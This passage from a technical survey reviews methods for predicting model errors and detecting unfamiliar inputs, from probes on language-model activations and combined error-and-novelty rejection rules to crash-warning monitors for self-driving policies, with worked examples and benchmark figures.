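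For translations, perplexity was the better single score even on the mixture. One unfamiliar dataset consisted of legal texts, which share much of their vocabulary with the training data. The novelty scores didn't mark them as unfamiliar, but this did no harm because the model translated them better than any other unfamiliar texts.

The fitted combination is a small error predictor. Ren and colleagues used a tenth of the examples and their automatic quality scores to learn how much weight to give each measure. The combination did better than the other three scores on both mixtures, but slightly worse than perplexity alone on familiar summaries.

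### Predicting errors before the answer

Perplexity is available only after a model has generated an answer. Recent studies instead try to predict errors from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes the question. They mostly use a linear probe, which multiplies the activations h at one layer and token by learned weights w and adds up the results:

score = w · h

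*No Answer Needed* (2025) reports that a linear probe on a single layer, trained on activations from the question alone, can predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Earlier probes were typically trained to classify a complete statement, or a question together with its answer, as true or false. The paper distinguishes its task from predicting whether a question is answerable, because a model can also fail on an answerable question. A system with such a probe could refuse a question or pass it to a person before generating an answer.

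*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate probe for each layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt. Some probes predict how often the model succeeds at a task, and others predict whether its majority answer is correct. The study chooses one probe before using the test set, which it uses only once. If someone instead picked the best of 100 probes by test score, that score would be high partly by luck.

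The study also trains predictors that use only the words in the prompt or the number of words. If long problems are usually harder, a word count can predict errors without the model's activations. A probe has to predict errors better than these predictors do to show that the activations add information.

Simple cues can also stop working on a new task. Kamath and colleagues tried question length as an input to their calibrator and found no benefit. They suggest that a long question may be easier in SQuAD because it has more words to match against the passage, but harder in HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step reasoning questions, because it joins two conditions. If a probe has learned a cue like this, high accuracy on one set of questions is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Testing a probe on a different task is therefore more informative than testing it on more questions from the same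 one.

### Subtracting the error that no model can avoid

Error predictors estimate a model's total error, including the part that comes from ambiguous inputs. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, propose to subtract that part. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains an error predictor e(x), estimates the irreducible error a(x), and takes the difference as the epistemic uncertainty:

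u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

Suppose a model forecasts a temperature of 20 degrees, but under the same conditions the temperature averages 23 degrees with a variance of 4. The expected squared error is 4 + (20 − 23)² = 13. The best possible forecast, 23 degrees, would still have an expected squared error of 4, so better data or a better model could reduce the error by at most 9.

A monitor that decides whether to act on a forecast needs the total of 13, because an unavoidable error can do as much harm as any other. A system that chooses which examples to have labelled needs the difference of 9.

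Lahlou and colleagues describe three ways to obtain a(x). If the outcomes contain no randomness, a(x) is zero. If an experimenter can measure the same input repeatedly, the variance of the results gives an estimate. If neither applies, they set a(x) to zero and use the total error as an upper limit on epistemic uncertainty.

The method can also find errors that an ensemble misses. Disagreement between networks is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, but networks of the same type may all make the same mistake. For example, every network might forecast 20 degrees when the actual temperature is 23. The networks don't disagree, but an error predictor trained on such cases can learn to predict the error.

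As with ConfidNet, it matters which errors the predictor is trained on. The main model's errors on its own training data are too small, so Lahlou and colleagues use its errors on examples it has not seen. In active learning, they record the current model's error on each newly labelled example before adding that example to the training set. But once the model has learned from the example, the recorded error is out of date.

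Lahlou and colleagues give the error predictor extra inputs, mainly the density of the training data around the input x and the variance of the model's prediction. If errors were large where the density was low, the predictor can predict smaller errors in a region as more examples are added there. In their tests, x alone was not enough for reliable estimates. The predictor therefore uses novelty as one of its inputs and learns from past errors how much weight to give it.

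In one experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images. To get examples of errors on unfamiliar images for training, they trained copies of the classifier, leaving some CIFAR-10 classes out of each. Their score and an ensemble detected the house numbers equally well, with an AUROC of 0.933, but their score agreed better with the classifier's loss (a rank correlation of 0.426 against 0.381). This experiment does not test whether the score can separate right from wrong answers on unfamiliar images, because the house numbers were new classes and the classifier had no right answer to give. The loss measured how strongly the classifier favored its ten classes.

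### Error predictors on unfamiliar inputs

An error predictor is also a learned model, so it may fail on inputs unlike its training data. Before trusting its forecast for a strange input, a designer would want to know whether that input resembles the predictor's training data, which raises the original question about novelty again. A third model that checks the error predictor would have the same weakness. The example of odd and even points shows a limit on monitors that also applies to error predictors.

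A predictor's design can make such failures more likely. ConfidNet starts from the classifier's own features, so if a ruler in a photo makes the classifier confidently wrong about a mole, it may mislead ConfidNet too. A random-forest calibrator cannot extend a trend beyond its training data, so if the longest training passage has 800 words, it treats a 5,000-word passage as if it had about 800.

Some results for language support the objection. Kamath and colleagues found that training the calibrator on one unfamiliar dataset helped most when the test dataset was similar. Training on either of two datasets that use snippets from web pages helped on the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because only its questions focused on multi-step reasoning. The calibrator was also poor at recognising questions that the passage does not answer. These look much like ordinary SQuAD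 questions, but a model trained only on answerable questions gets all of them wrong. The calibrator scored 54.0% at identifying them, only slightly above the majority baseline of 48.9%.

There is also evidence that error predictors can work beyond their training data. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator beat softmax on all 20 pairs of datasets, although it was never trained on the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. It also beat softmax on average when trained on SQuAD alone. In FD-Shifts, ConfidNet ranked errors on corrupted images better than the dropout average did, with AUROCs of 0.846 against 0.821 on CIFAR-100 and 0.878 against 0.866 on CIFAR-10. On unseen sub-classes of CIFAR-100, both scored 0.784. ConfidNet ranked errors worst on the familiar photographs in iWildCam, with an AUROC of 0.708, so unfamiliar inputs were not its main problem.

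An error predictor may carry over to unfamiliar inputs better than the model it monitors because its task can be simpler. A calibrator, for example, can estimate the chance of error from a few numbers, such as the model's confidence, without being able to answer the question itself. It can be useful even if the relationship between those numbers and the chance of error holds only roughly. It becomes unreliable when a shift reverses that relationship, for instance when noise makes the model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

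Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman found in 2022 that a second model trained directly on inputs gives poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues cite this result and argue that adding information about the training set, such as its density around an input, addresses the concern. The added information can help only if the second model's training examples include known errors on low-density inputs. If the engineer collects errors only on familiar images, the model has no such examples and can only guess the error on unfamiliar ones.

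An engineer can measure part of this risk by training the predictor without one kind of shift and then testing it on that shift, as Kamath and colleagues did. With labelled examples of five shifts, the engineer can train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each shift has been left out once. The worst of the five results is a more cautious guide than the average, since the next shift may resemble none of these five shifts. For a robot, this test requires recorded failures under each condition, which are much harder to collect than wrong answers to questions.

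## Rejecting on two scores, error risk and novelty

Error predictors can fail on inputs unlike their own training data, and novelty scores miss errors on familiar inputs, so a designer may want to use both. In 2021 Kim, Koo and Hwang published *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, which tests whether a monitor rejects both familiar images that the classifier gets wrong and images from new classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022) write in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that the benchmark showed some novelty detectors did poorly on this combined task, but that it used only one setting of the penalties for errors and did not specify the share of unfamiliar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* still reported a conflict between rejecting errors and rejecting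 novel inputs in 2026, for models that take several kinds of input.

### The best rule for a mixture of inputs

Two later papers worked out what an ideal monitor would do: Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, and Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*. Suppose a share π of the inputs in use is unfamiliar. Write p(x) for the density of familiar inputs at x, q(x) for the density of unfamiliar ones, and r(x) for the chance that the classifier is wrong if x is familiar. Accepting a wrong answer on a familiar input costs 1, accepting any unfamiliar input costs C, and rejecting a familiar input costs c. Rejecting an unfamiliar input costs nothing. The expected costs at x are then

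cost of accepting = (1 − π) · p(x) · r(x) + π · q(x) · C

cost of rejecting = (1 − π) · p(x) · c

The decision on one input doesn't affect the others, so choosing the cheaper option for each input minimises the total cost. Dividing both lines by (1 − π) · p(x) gives the rule: accept when

r(x) + k · g(x) < c, where g(x) = q(x) / p(x) and k = πC / (1 − π)

The density ratio g measures how much more likely the input is under the unfamiliar source than under the familiar one. Suppose one input in ten is unfamiliar, accepting an unfamiliar input is as bad as an error on a familiar input (C = 1), and the penalty for rejecting an input is 0.3. Then k is 1/9, or about 0.11.

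| Error risk r | Density ratio g | r + 0.11g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.38 | Reject, for novelty |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 | Reject, for likely error |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 | Accept |

No threshold on a single score can produce all three decisions. The first and third inputs have the same error risk, so a monitor that uses only error risk must treat them alike. A monitor that uses only the density ratio can't reject the second input and accept the third, because the second looks far more familiar.

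Narasimhan and colleagues describe the rule as a confidence threshold that changes from input to input. In the example, the monitor accepts an answer if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7 + 0.11g. An input with a density ratio g of 1 needs a confidence above 0.81, and the monitor rejects any input with a ratio above 2.7, whatever the confidence. If there are no unfamiliar inputs, k is 0 and the threshold is the same for every input, which is Chow's rule from 1970. If errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty, only the density ratio matters.

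The borderline decisions depend on the penalty for rejecting an input. If rejecting an unfamiliar input also carried a penalty of 0.3, for instance because a person has to look at it, k would fall to 0.078, and the first input would score 0.28 and pass.

Softmax confidence can't replace both scores, even for new classes. Suppose an ideal classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given an image that is a fox with probability 90%, a cat with 9% and a dog with 1%. It has no output for foxes, so it divides all the probability between cat and dog and outputs "cat" with 90% confidence. If a second image is a cat with probability 55% and a dog with 45%, it outputs "cat" with 55% confidence. A softmax monitor would reject the second image before the first, although "cat" is six times as likely to be right for the second. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that rejecting inputs by softmax confidence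 can be arbitrarily bad, and that the maximum logit can fail for the same reason.

### Estimating the density ratio

The ratio g depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from, which can't be determined from the training data. Franc and colleagues prove that no method using only familiar data, however much there is, can be guaranteed to learn the best rule for every possible source of unfamiliar inputs. The result resembles the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation.

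Both papers therefore use recordings of unlabelled inputs from the system in use. An engineer trains a second classifier to tell recorded inputs from training inputs, and its output shows how much denser the recordings are than the training data at x. Call this number m. If a share ρ of the recordings is unfamiliar, then m = ρg + (1 − ρ), so

g = (m − 1 + ρ) / ρ

When ρ = 0.1, m = 1.2 gives a ratio of 3 and m = 1.0 gives a ratio of 1. These are the first and third inputs in the table, so a modest error in m can reverse the decision when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

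The share ρ is unknown, but we can estimate it from the recordings. In regions where unfamiliar inputs never occur, g is 0 and m equals 1 − ρ. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate ρ from a small set of inputs that they assume come from such regions. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, estimates it as an extra parameter of the second classifier. Neither method works if part of the unfamiliar source looks just like the familiar data.

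Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on an ImageNet classifier, using a set of images of which half were unfamiliar. Their measure gives equal weight to the error rate among accepted familiar images and the share of unfamiliar images accepted, then averages the result over all acceptance rates. It is given in percent, and lower is better. The last column pairs softmax with whichever published novelty score from their main comparison did best.

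| Unfamiliar images | Softmax alone | Estimated ratio alone | Both, by the rule | Softmax and best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5 | 14.3 | 6.4 | 17.0 |
| NINCO | 13.6 | 16.7 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| iNaturalist | 9.4 | 12.7 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Textures | 12.2 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

The combination did far better than either part alone, as the theory predicts. But the recordings contained images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test, so the second classifier had already been exposed to that kind of novelty. The published scores did not have this advantage. On SSB-hard and NINCO, whose images resemble ImageNet's classes, combining them with softmax gave almost no improvement over softmax alone.

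Narasimhan and colleagues tested what happens when the unfamiliar images used in training differ from those in the test. They trained on CIFAR-100 and gave accepting an unfamiliar image three times the weight of misclassifying a familiar one. When the unfamiliar training images were a random collection and the test used house numbers, the learned ratio gave an average risk of 0.289. Replacing it with a simple published score gave 0.223, and softmax alone gave 0.318. When the unfamiliar images in both training and test were scenes from the same dataset, the learned ratio did slightly better than the published score (0.199 against 0.210).

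A poor novelty score can also make a monitor worse than softmax alone. In the first experiment, adding a score called the residual raised the average risk on textures from 0.350 to 0.461.

### SIRC, a second score that adjusts softmax confidence

Xia and Bouganis had proposed a more cautious combination before either paper derived the best rule. Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) takes a main score S₁, such as softmax confidence, and a second score S₂ that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs:

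SIRC = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest value S₁ can take, which is 1 for softmax confidence. The first bracket is then the estimated error risk, and the second is a multiplier that grows as the input looks stranger. The constants can be computed from familiar data alone, with a equal to the mean of S₂ minus three standard deviations and b equal to one divided by the standard deviation.

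The factor is 1.05 for an ordinary image, so SIRC ranks such images almost exactly as softmax does. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and 8.4 at five. An image five standard deviations below the mean with 95% confidence ranks about level with an ordinary image at 60%.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nine unfamiliar datasets. One second score they tried was the residual, which measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. The table shows the share of each group that passed when the threshold was set to accept 95% of correctly classified familiar images.

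| Score | Familiar errors passed | Unfamiliar images passed |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC (softmax and residual) | 52% | 35% |

On average, SIRC stopped as many unfamiliar images as the energy score did, without letting through more misclassified familiar images. The results varied widely with the type of unfamiliar image. On random noise, SIRC reduced the share let through from 57% to 11%, but on new classes similar to the familiar ones, both scores let through 60%.

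SIRC also lost little when the second score was useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than guessing, but SIRC passed 27.3% of the frames, compared with 26.5% for softmax. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, passed 45%, while energy alone passed 14%.

The drawback of this caution is that SIRC multiplies the two scores, while the best rule adds them. If softmax confidence is 99.99%, the risk is 0.0001, and multiplying it by 8.4 still leaves it below 0.001. SIRC therefore accepts very confident answers on quite strange inputs, which the additive rule can reject. When Franc and colleagues gave both methods the ratio estimated by POSCOD, SIRC scored 14.3 on SSB-hard and the additive rule scored 6.4. With published novelty scores in place of the ratio, SIRC sometimes did better. Adding makes sense when the second score is close to a density ratio, but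 many novelty scores are on other scales.

### Two thresholds, DS-F1 and DS-AURC

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* gives each score its own threshold, so the system accepts an answer only if the input looks familiar enough and the confidence is high enough. With limits of 0.3 on error risk and 2 on the density ratio, this check makes the same three decisions as the additive rule in the example. The two rules differ when both scores are moderately bad. The check accepts an input with a risk of 0.25 and a ratio of 1.5, but the additive rule gives it a combined score of 0.42 and rejects it.

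The paper also introduces two measures, where DS stands for double scoring. DS-F1 is the best F1 score that any pair of thresholds can achieve:

DS-F1 = max over both thresholds of 2 · (right familiar answers accepted) / (all inputs accepted + all familiar inputs)

DS-AURC extends AURC, the average error rate among accepted outputs. For each share of familiar inputs accepted, it uses the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest risk. An accepted output counts as a failure if it is wrong or if its input is unfamiliar.

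A joint measure is useful because separate measures can move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-100, training with CutMix, which pastes parts of images into one another, slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as unfamiliar, but it made errors on familiar images harder to detect. The loss was larger than the gain when the two were measured jointly. With softmax as the only score, DS-AURC rose from 202 to 258 on unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-100's and from 368 to 427 on very different ones (times 1,000, lower is better).

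Double scoring can't do worse than softmax alone on these measures, because the thresholds are chosen using the test labels, and setting the novelty threshold low enough for everything to pass leaves only the softmax monitor. A tiny improvement therefore means little. The next table gives DS-AURC for softmax paired with different novelty scores on the OpenOOD benchmark, a standard collection of tests for novelty detectors. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the risk also depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains.

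| Second score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax only) | 202 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |
| ViM | 198 | 321 | 232 | 82 |
| Gram | 201 | 313 | 241 | 97 |

For CIFAR-100, the near images come from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The best second score in the study lowered DS-AURC by 15% on the far images and 3% on the near ones. For ImageNet, the reductions were 21% and 6%. DS-F1 changed little under near shifts, rising by at most 0.25 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.1 under far shifts. Novelty scores therefore help most when inputs are clearly unlike the training data, and add little when a new class resembles a known one.

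A second score can be useful even if it performs poorly by itself. On the far CIFAR-100 images, Gram, which compares correlations between features, had an AURC of 549 when used alone, much worse than softmax. Yet combining softmax with Gram worked better there than combining it with any other score tested.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The near-shift DS-AURC on CIFAR-100 is 198 with ViM as the novelty score and softmax as the confidence score, but 673 with the roles reversed. Swapping the two scores should change nothing, because an input has to pass both thresholds either way. The gap probably comes from how the program searched for thresholds.

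### SURE+ and the gain from better training

SURE+ improves the classifier instead of the monitor. It trains on blends of two images and on images mixed with textures, and uses an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The final network uses a running average of the weights from training. SURE+ drops two parts of an earlier recipe, SURE, because they added complexity for little benefit.

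On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as the only score, it also lowered DS-AURC from 202 to 173 under near shifts and from 368 to 314 under far shifts. This gain from better training was about five times the gain from the best novelty score under near shifts, and about the same under far shifts. The two gains combined well: adding a nearest-neighbour score to SURE+ lowered DS-AURC under far shifts to 253. SURE did worse than ordinary training under far shifts, with a DS-AURC of 393, despite an accuracy of 80.6%.

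SURE+ wasn't always the best choice. For a large transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, it had the highest accuracy (88.5%). But under near shifts, with the Mahalanobis distance as the second score, its DS-AURC was 155, worse than the 140 of PixMix, a simpler method that mixes images with textures and similar pictures.

### When accepting an unfamiliar input is not a failure

These methods differ in how they treat unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right. Xia and Bouganis define unfamiliar inputs as those from new classes, which the model cannot get right, and treat covariate shift as a separate problem. The two-score rule and DS-F1 don't exclude covariate shift, but they count every accepted unfamiliar input as a failure. The evaluation protocol in *Typicalness-Aware Learning* (2024), a paper on failure detection, instead accepts right answers under covariate shift, much like the error-based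 definitions of Guérin and colleagues and of Averly and Chao.

| Method or measure | Right answer on an unfamiliar input | What it needs to know about unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-score rule | A failure if accepted | Their density relative to familiar inputs |
| SIRC | Impossible by definition | Nothing |
| DS-F1 and DS-AURC | A failure if accepted | Which test inputs are unfamiliar |
| *Typicalness-Aware Learning* protocol | A success if accepted | The right answers under covariate shift |

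The choice can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the model was right on 800 of 850 familiar inputs and 90 of 150 unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector accepts all 850 familiar inputs and gets an F1 score of 0.94 by the DS-F1 formula. A perfect failure detector accepts all 890 right answers and gets 0.92, because the 90 on unfamiliar inputs count against it. If the formula credited all right answers and used all 1,000 inputs in place of the familiar ones, the failure detector would get 0.94 and the novelty detector 0.86.

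The two-score rule can handle both new classes and covariate shift if the novelty term also includes e(x), the chance that the model is wrong on an unfamiliar input like x:

r(x) + k · e(x) · g(x) < c

For a new class, e is 1 and the total stays the same. For the first input in the worked example, an e of 0.2 lowers the total from 0.38 to 0.12, so the monitor accepts the input. The network that Guérin and colleagues tested had an error rate of about 0.2 on moderately brightened images. But e is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the shift, and an engineer who has such examples could instead train an error predictor, as Kamath and colleagues did.

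### Thresholds when the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown

A designer can choose how heavily to penalize errors and stops, but usually can't control the share of unfamiliar inputs and may know little about it. One option is to set the threshold on familiar data alone, so that it accepts, say, 95% of the right answers. The resulting error rate still depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs. The table applies the pass rates from the SIRC experiment to three possible shares, for a classifier that is 81% accurate on familiar images. It gives the proportion of accepted images that are either unfamiliar or familiar but misclassified.

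| Unfamiliar share of inputs | Softmax | Energy | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 15.2% |
| 50% | 40.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% |

The energy score does worse than the softmax score when unfamiliar images are rare and better when they make up half of the inputs. Xia and Bouganis found similar crossovers when they varied the share of unfamiliar images and the penalties for errors.

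Franc and colleagues removed the share from the problem itself. Their designer sets a minimum share t of familiar inputs to accept and a weight α for unfamiliar inputs that get through, and the constant in the best rule becomes

k = αt / (1 − α)

With equal weights and t = 0.9, for instance, k is 0.9. The monitor doesn't require a value for π, and the share in the recordings need not match the share in later use. But to minimise the total harm, the designer would have to choose α so that k equals πC / (1 − π), which depends on the unknown share. The formulation suits a designer who has a firm limit on needless stops and a rough idea of how serious the two kinds of failure are.

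Thresholds tuned on one mixture can also work poorly on another. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* set thresholds on familiar CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to a mixture with handwritten digits. The pair of thresholds achieved an F1 score of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for softmax alone and 31.9 for a pair chosen on the digits. Using thresholds from the wrong mixture therefore lowered F1 by more than adding the second score raised it. The paper suggests that generated images could one day be used to simulate the shifts a system might encounter, which would help only if they resembled the real ones.

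Without recordings, a designer can at least check which decisions depend on the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. In the worked example, k is 0.01 if 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and 0.43 if 30% are. The input with a density ratio of 3 scores 0.08 and passes if the share is 1%, but at 30% even the input with a ratio of 1 scores 0.48 and is rejected. The monitor rejects the input with an error risk of 0.4 whatever the share.

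## Predicting crashes from unfamiliar images in driving and navigation

A driving policy produces about ten steering angles a second, and few of them are simply right or wrong, so its errors are harder to count than wrong labels. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that nobody usually knows the best angle for a new scene, or how far from it an angle must be to count as an error. They therefore count an episode as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road.

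One bad steering angle may do no harm, because the policy can correct it a moment later, but small errors can add up. A car at 30 miles an hour that points one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways by about 23 cm a second. With a metre to spare, it leaves the lane after a little over four seconds, even though no single steering angle was far wrong. As the car drifts, its camera records views from near the edge of the road, which are rare in the training data if the human drivers kept to the middle. The policy's earlier errors have then led to unfamiliar images, and these may make it steer worse, so the drift grows.

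An alarm also has to come early enough for a person or a backup system to act on it. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres during a three-second warning. False alarms add up over a drive. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each three-second interval, independently of the others, a ten-minute drive has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

### SelfOracle and the reconstruction error

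Stocco, Weiss and colleagues built a monitor called SelfOracle around an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary driving images, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The novelty score depends only on the camera image and is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt image.

The researchers tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator with three policies, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, which had learned to stay in a lane by imitating a human driver. The policies could drive several laps on each of three tracks without failing. The researchers then added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and combinations of these, with the intensity rising and falling over 60 seconds. Each policy drove two laps of each track in seven altered conditions and in the ordinary one, for a total of 72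 simulations.

To set SelfOracle's threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors from ordinary driving. They then chose the value that a given share of those errors, the false alarm rate, should exceed. In one example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%. SelfOracle compares the average of the last few errors with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

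To score the alarms, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues divided recorded drives into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. They counted an alarm as correct if it fell in a window that ended 50 frames before a failure. Correct alarms therefore came roughly four to eight seconds ahead, and later ones earned no credit. They left out the 60 frames after each failure, when the simulator had put the car back on the road. The table gives the results for the best-known version of SelfOracle, which uses a variational autoencoder.

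| Intended false alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, ordinary conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

The false alarm rate is the share of windows without a coming failure that still triggered an alarm. In ordinary driving, a rate of 4.6% means about one false alarm a minute, and 0.2% means about one every 25 minutes. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares an image's features with those of training images, caught 33% of the failures at the looser setting, with a similar false alarm rate in altered conditions (9.7%).

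The 11.9% probably understates how often the alarm was on. The researchers assumed that one alarm starts a recovery procedure, so they left repeated false alarms out of the count. A version of SelfOracle that never raised an alarm had 16,242 safe windows in altered conditions, while the version in the table had 7,622 safe windows without an alarm. If the missing windows were all repeats, as the counting rule implies, an alarm was on in 53% of the safe windows, which is much closer to the 77% for windows before a failure.

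### Weather chosen to make the policies fail

The policies drove reliably in ordinary conditions, so almost all of the failures happened in unfamiliar ones, and the cell for errors on familiar inputs was nearly empty. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the weather changed would have caught practically every failure. The 77% is therefore weak evidence that SelfOracle can recognise an approaching crash, though it is good evidence that it can recognise strong rain or darkness.

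The result on warning time has the same weakness. SelfOracle's performance fell only slightly when Stocco, Weiss and colleagues required warnings up to six seconds ahead. They advise caution about this result because they had made the weather worsen gradually. The images were already unfamiliar long before a crash, so the weather alone may have triggered an early alarm.

Precision, the share of alarms that precede a failure, is more informative because it depends on how often a policy copes with strange weather. Chauffeur coped best, with 121 failures and about 8,200 safe windows, while DAVE-2 had 196 failures and about 4,300 safe windows. SelfOracle caught slightly more of Chauffeur's failures than of DAVE-2's (81% compared with 76%), but only 20% of its alarms for Chauffeur preceded a failure, compared with 33% for DAVE-2. The better policy had more false alarms for each correct one, as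 expected from Guérin and colleagues' analysis of image classifiers.

### Attention maps and faulty policies on sunny roads

A policy can also fail on a familiar road because it was poorly trained. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) added such failures to the test by running versions of DAVE-2 with deliberate faults, such as wrong labels in the training data or an unsuitable learning rate, in the sunny weather of the training images. These faulty policies produced 66% of the study's 349 failures. The rest came from the original DAVE-2 in bad weather.

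The monitor ThirdEye computes an attention map for each image, showing how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. On an ordinary drive, the map is brightest along the edges of the lane. Shortly before a failure, the bright areas can spread to the background. One of the best scores measures how much the map changes from one frame to the next. With this score, ThirdEye caught 99% of the failures with a precision of 44%, compared with 86% and 31% for SelfOracle. These figures are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

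One faulty policy missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier, but the reconstruction error crossed its threshold only after the car had left the road and the camera showed a strange scene. Across all the faulty policies, SelfOracle caught 97% of failures one second ahead but only 54% three seconds ahead. The failure itself partly caused the novelty, which therefore appeared too late to be very useful.

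### Disagreement among steering networks

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble on 265 failures from the same kinds of drives. Both methods measure uncertainty by how much the predicted steering angles vary. If five networks predict angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they predict −10, −2, 5, 9 and 18 degrees, the variance is about 91, although the average angle is nearly the same.

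The table gives the share of failures each monitor caught, averaged over the three warning times, and its overall precision.

| Monitor | Severe weather and darkness | Milder weather | Faulty policies in sun | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 92% | 95% | 79% |

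SelfOracle predicted failures nearly as well as the other monitors when the weather caused them, but far worse when the policy was at fault. It caught 41% of the faulty policies' failures three seconds ahead, while the ensemble caught 87%. The ensemble was also fast enough to be practical. Grewal and colleagues report that an ensemble of ten networks took less than 5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle took about 13, while ThirdEye was far slower than either.

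The ensemble's advantage is less clear for false alarms. Both this study and the one that introduced ThirdEye counted false alarms only on sunny drives with a sound policy. A monitor could raise an alarm throughout every rainy drive, including the stretches that the car handled safely, and none of these alarms would count as false. Such stretches were the main source of false alarms in the original SelfOracle test. The precision figures therefore can't show whether an ensemble distinguishes dangerous rain from harmless rain.

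The ranking of the older monitors also depends on details of the test. ThirdEye clearly beat SelfOracle in 2022, but SelfOracle had the better overall score in 2024. Grewal and colleagues matched the warning windows to each recording's frame rate and used the threshold that gave each monitor its best result. For SelfOracle, that threshold had a target false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 5% in the 2022 study.

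The ensemble's disagreement also did not always reflect the failing policy's own uncertainty. Grewal and colleagues trained new, reliable steering networks for the ensemble and ran them on existing recordings, some of which came from drives by the faulty policies. The networks probably disagreed because the faulty car had drifted to parts of the road where a good steering angle was harder to choose. If so, their disagreement would still be a useful warning, but it would measure how difficult the situation was, not what the faulty policy was about to do.

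Two studies from 2026 use more complex driving systems, but neither repeats the SelfOracle test. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) tried to predict when the planner VAD would choose a path with a large average position error. A predictor trained on the planner's internal features had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path had an AUROC of 0.924. A monitor may therefore need the policy's planned action, but not necessarily the network's internal features.

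*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trains a monitor to predict collisions for Baidu's Apollo driving system. It then searches a simulator for situations where the monitor predicts wrongly and trains the monitor further on them. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds before the collision. The monitor is an error predictor for whole episodes, and the simulator supplies failures that would be too dangerous to collect on a road.

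### Out-of-distribution by cost

A robot can also detect a change by keeping track of how well its task is going. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, give each run a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. They call a new set of environments out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training:

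C_new(π) > C_train(π)

An environment includes everything outside the robot, such as obstacles, wind or the object to grasp. New wallpaper does not count as a shift if it does not affect the policy's actions. This definition of shift resembles the error-based definition of Guérin and colleagues, but applies to the average over many runs instead of a single input.

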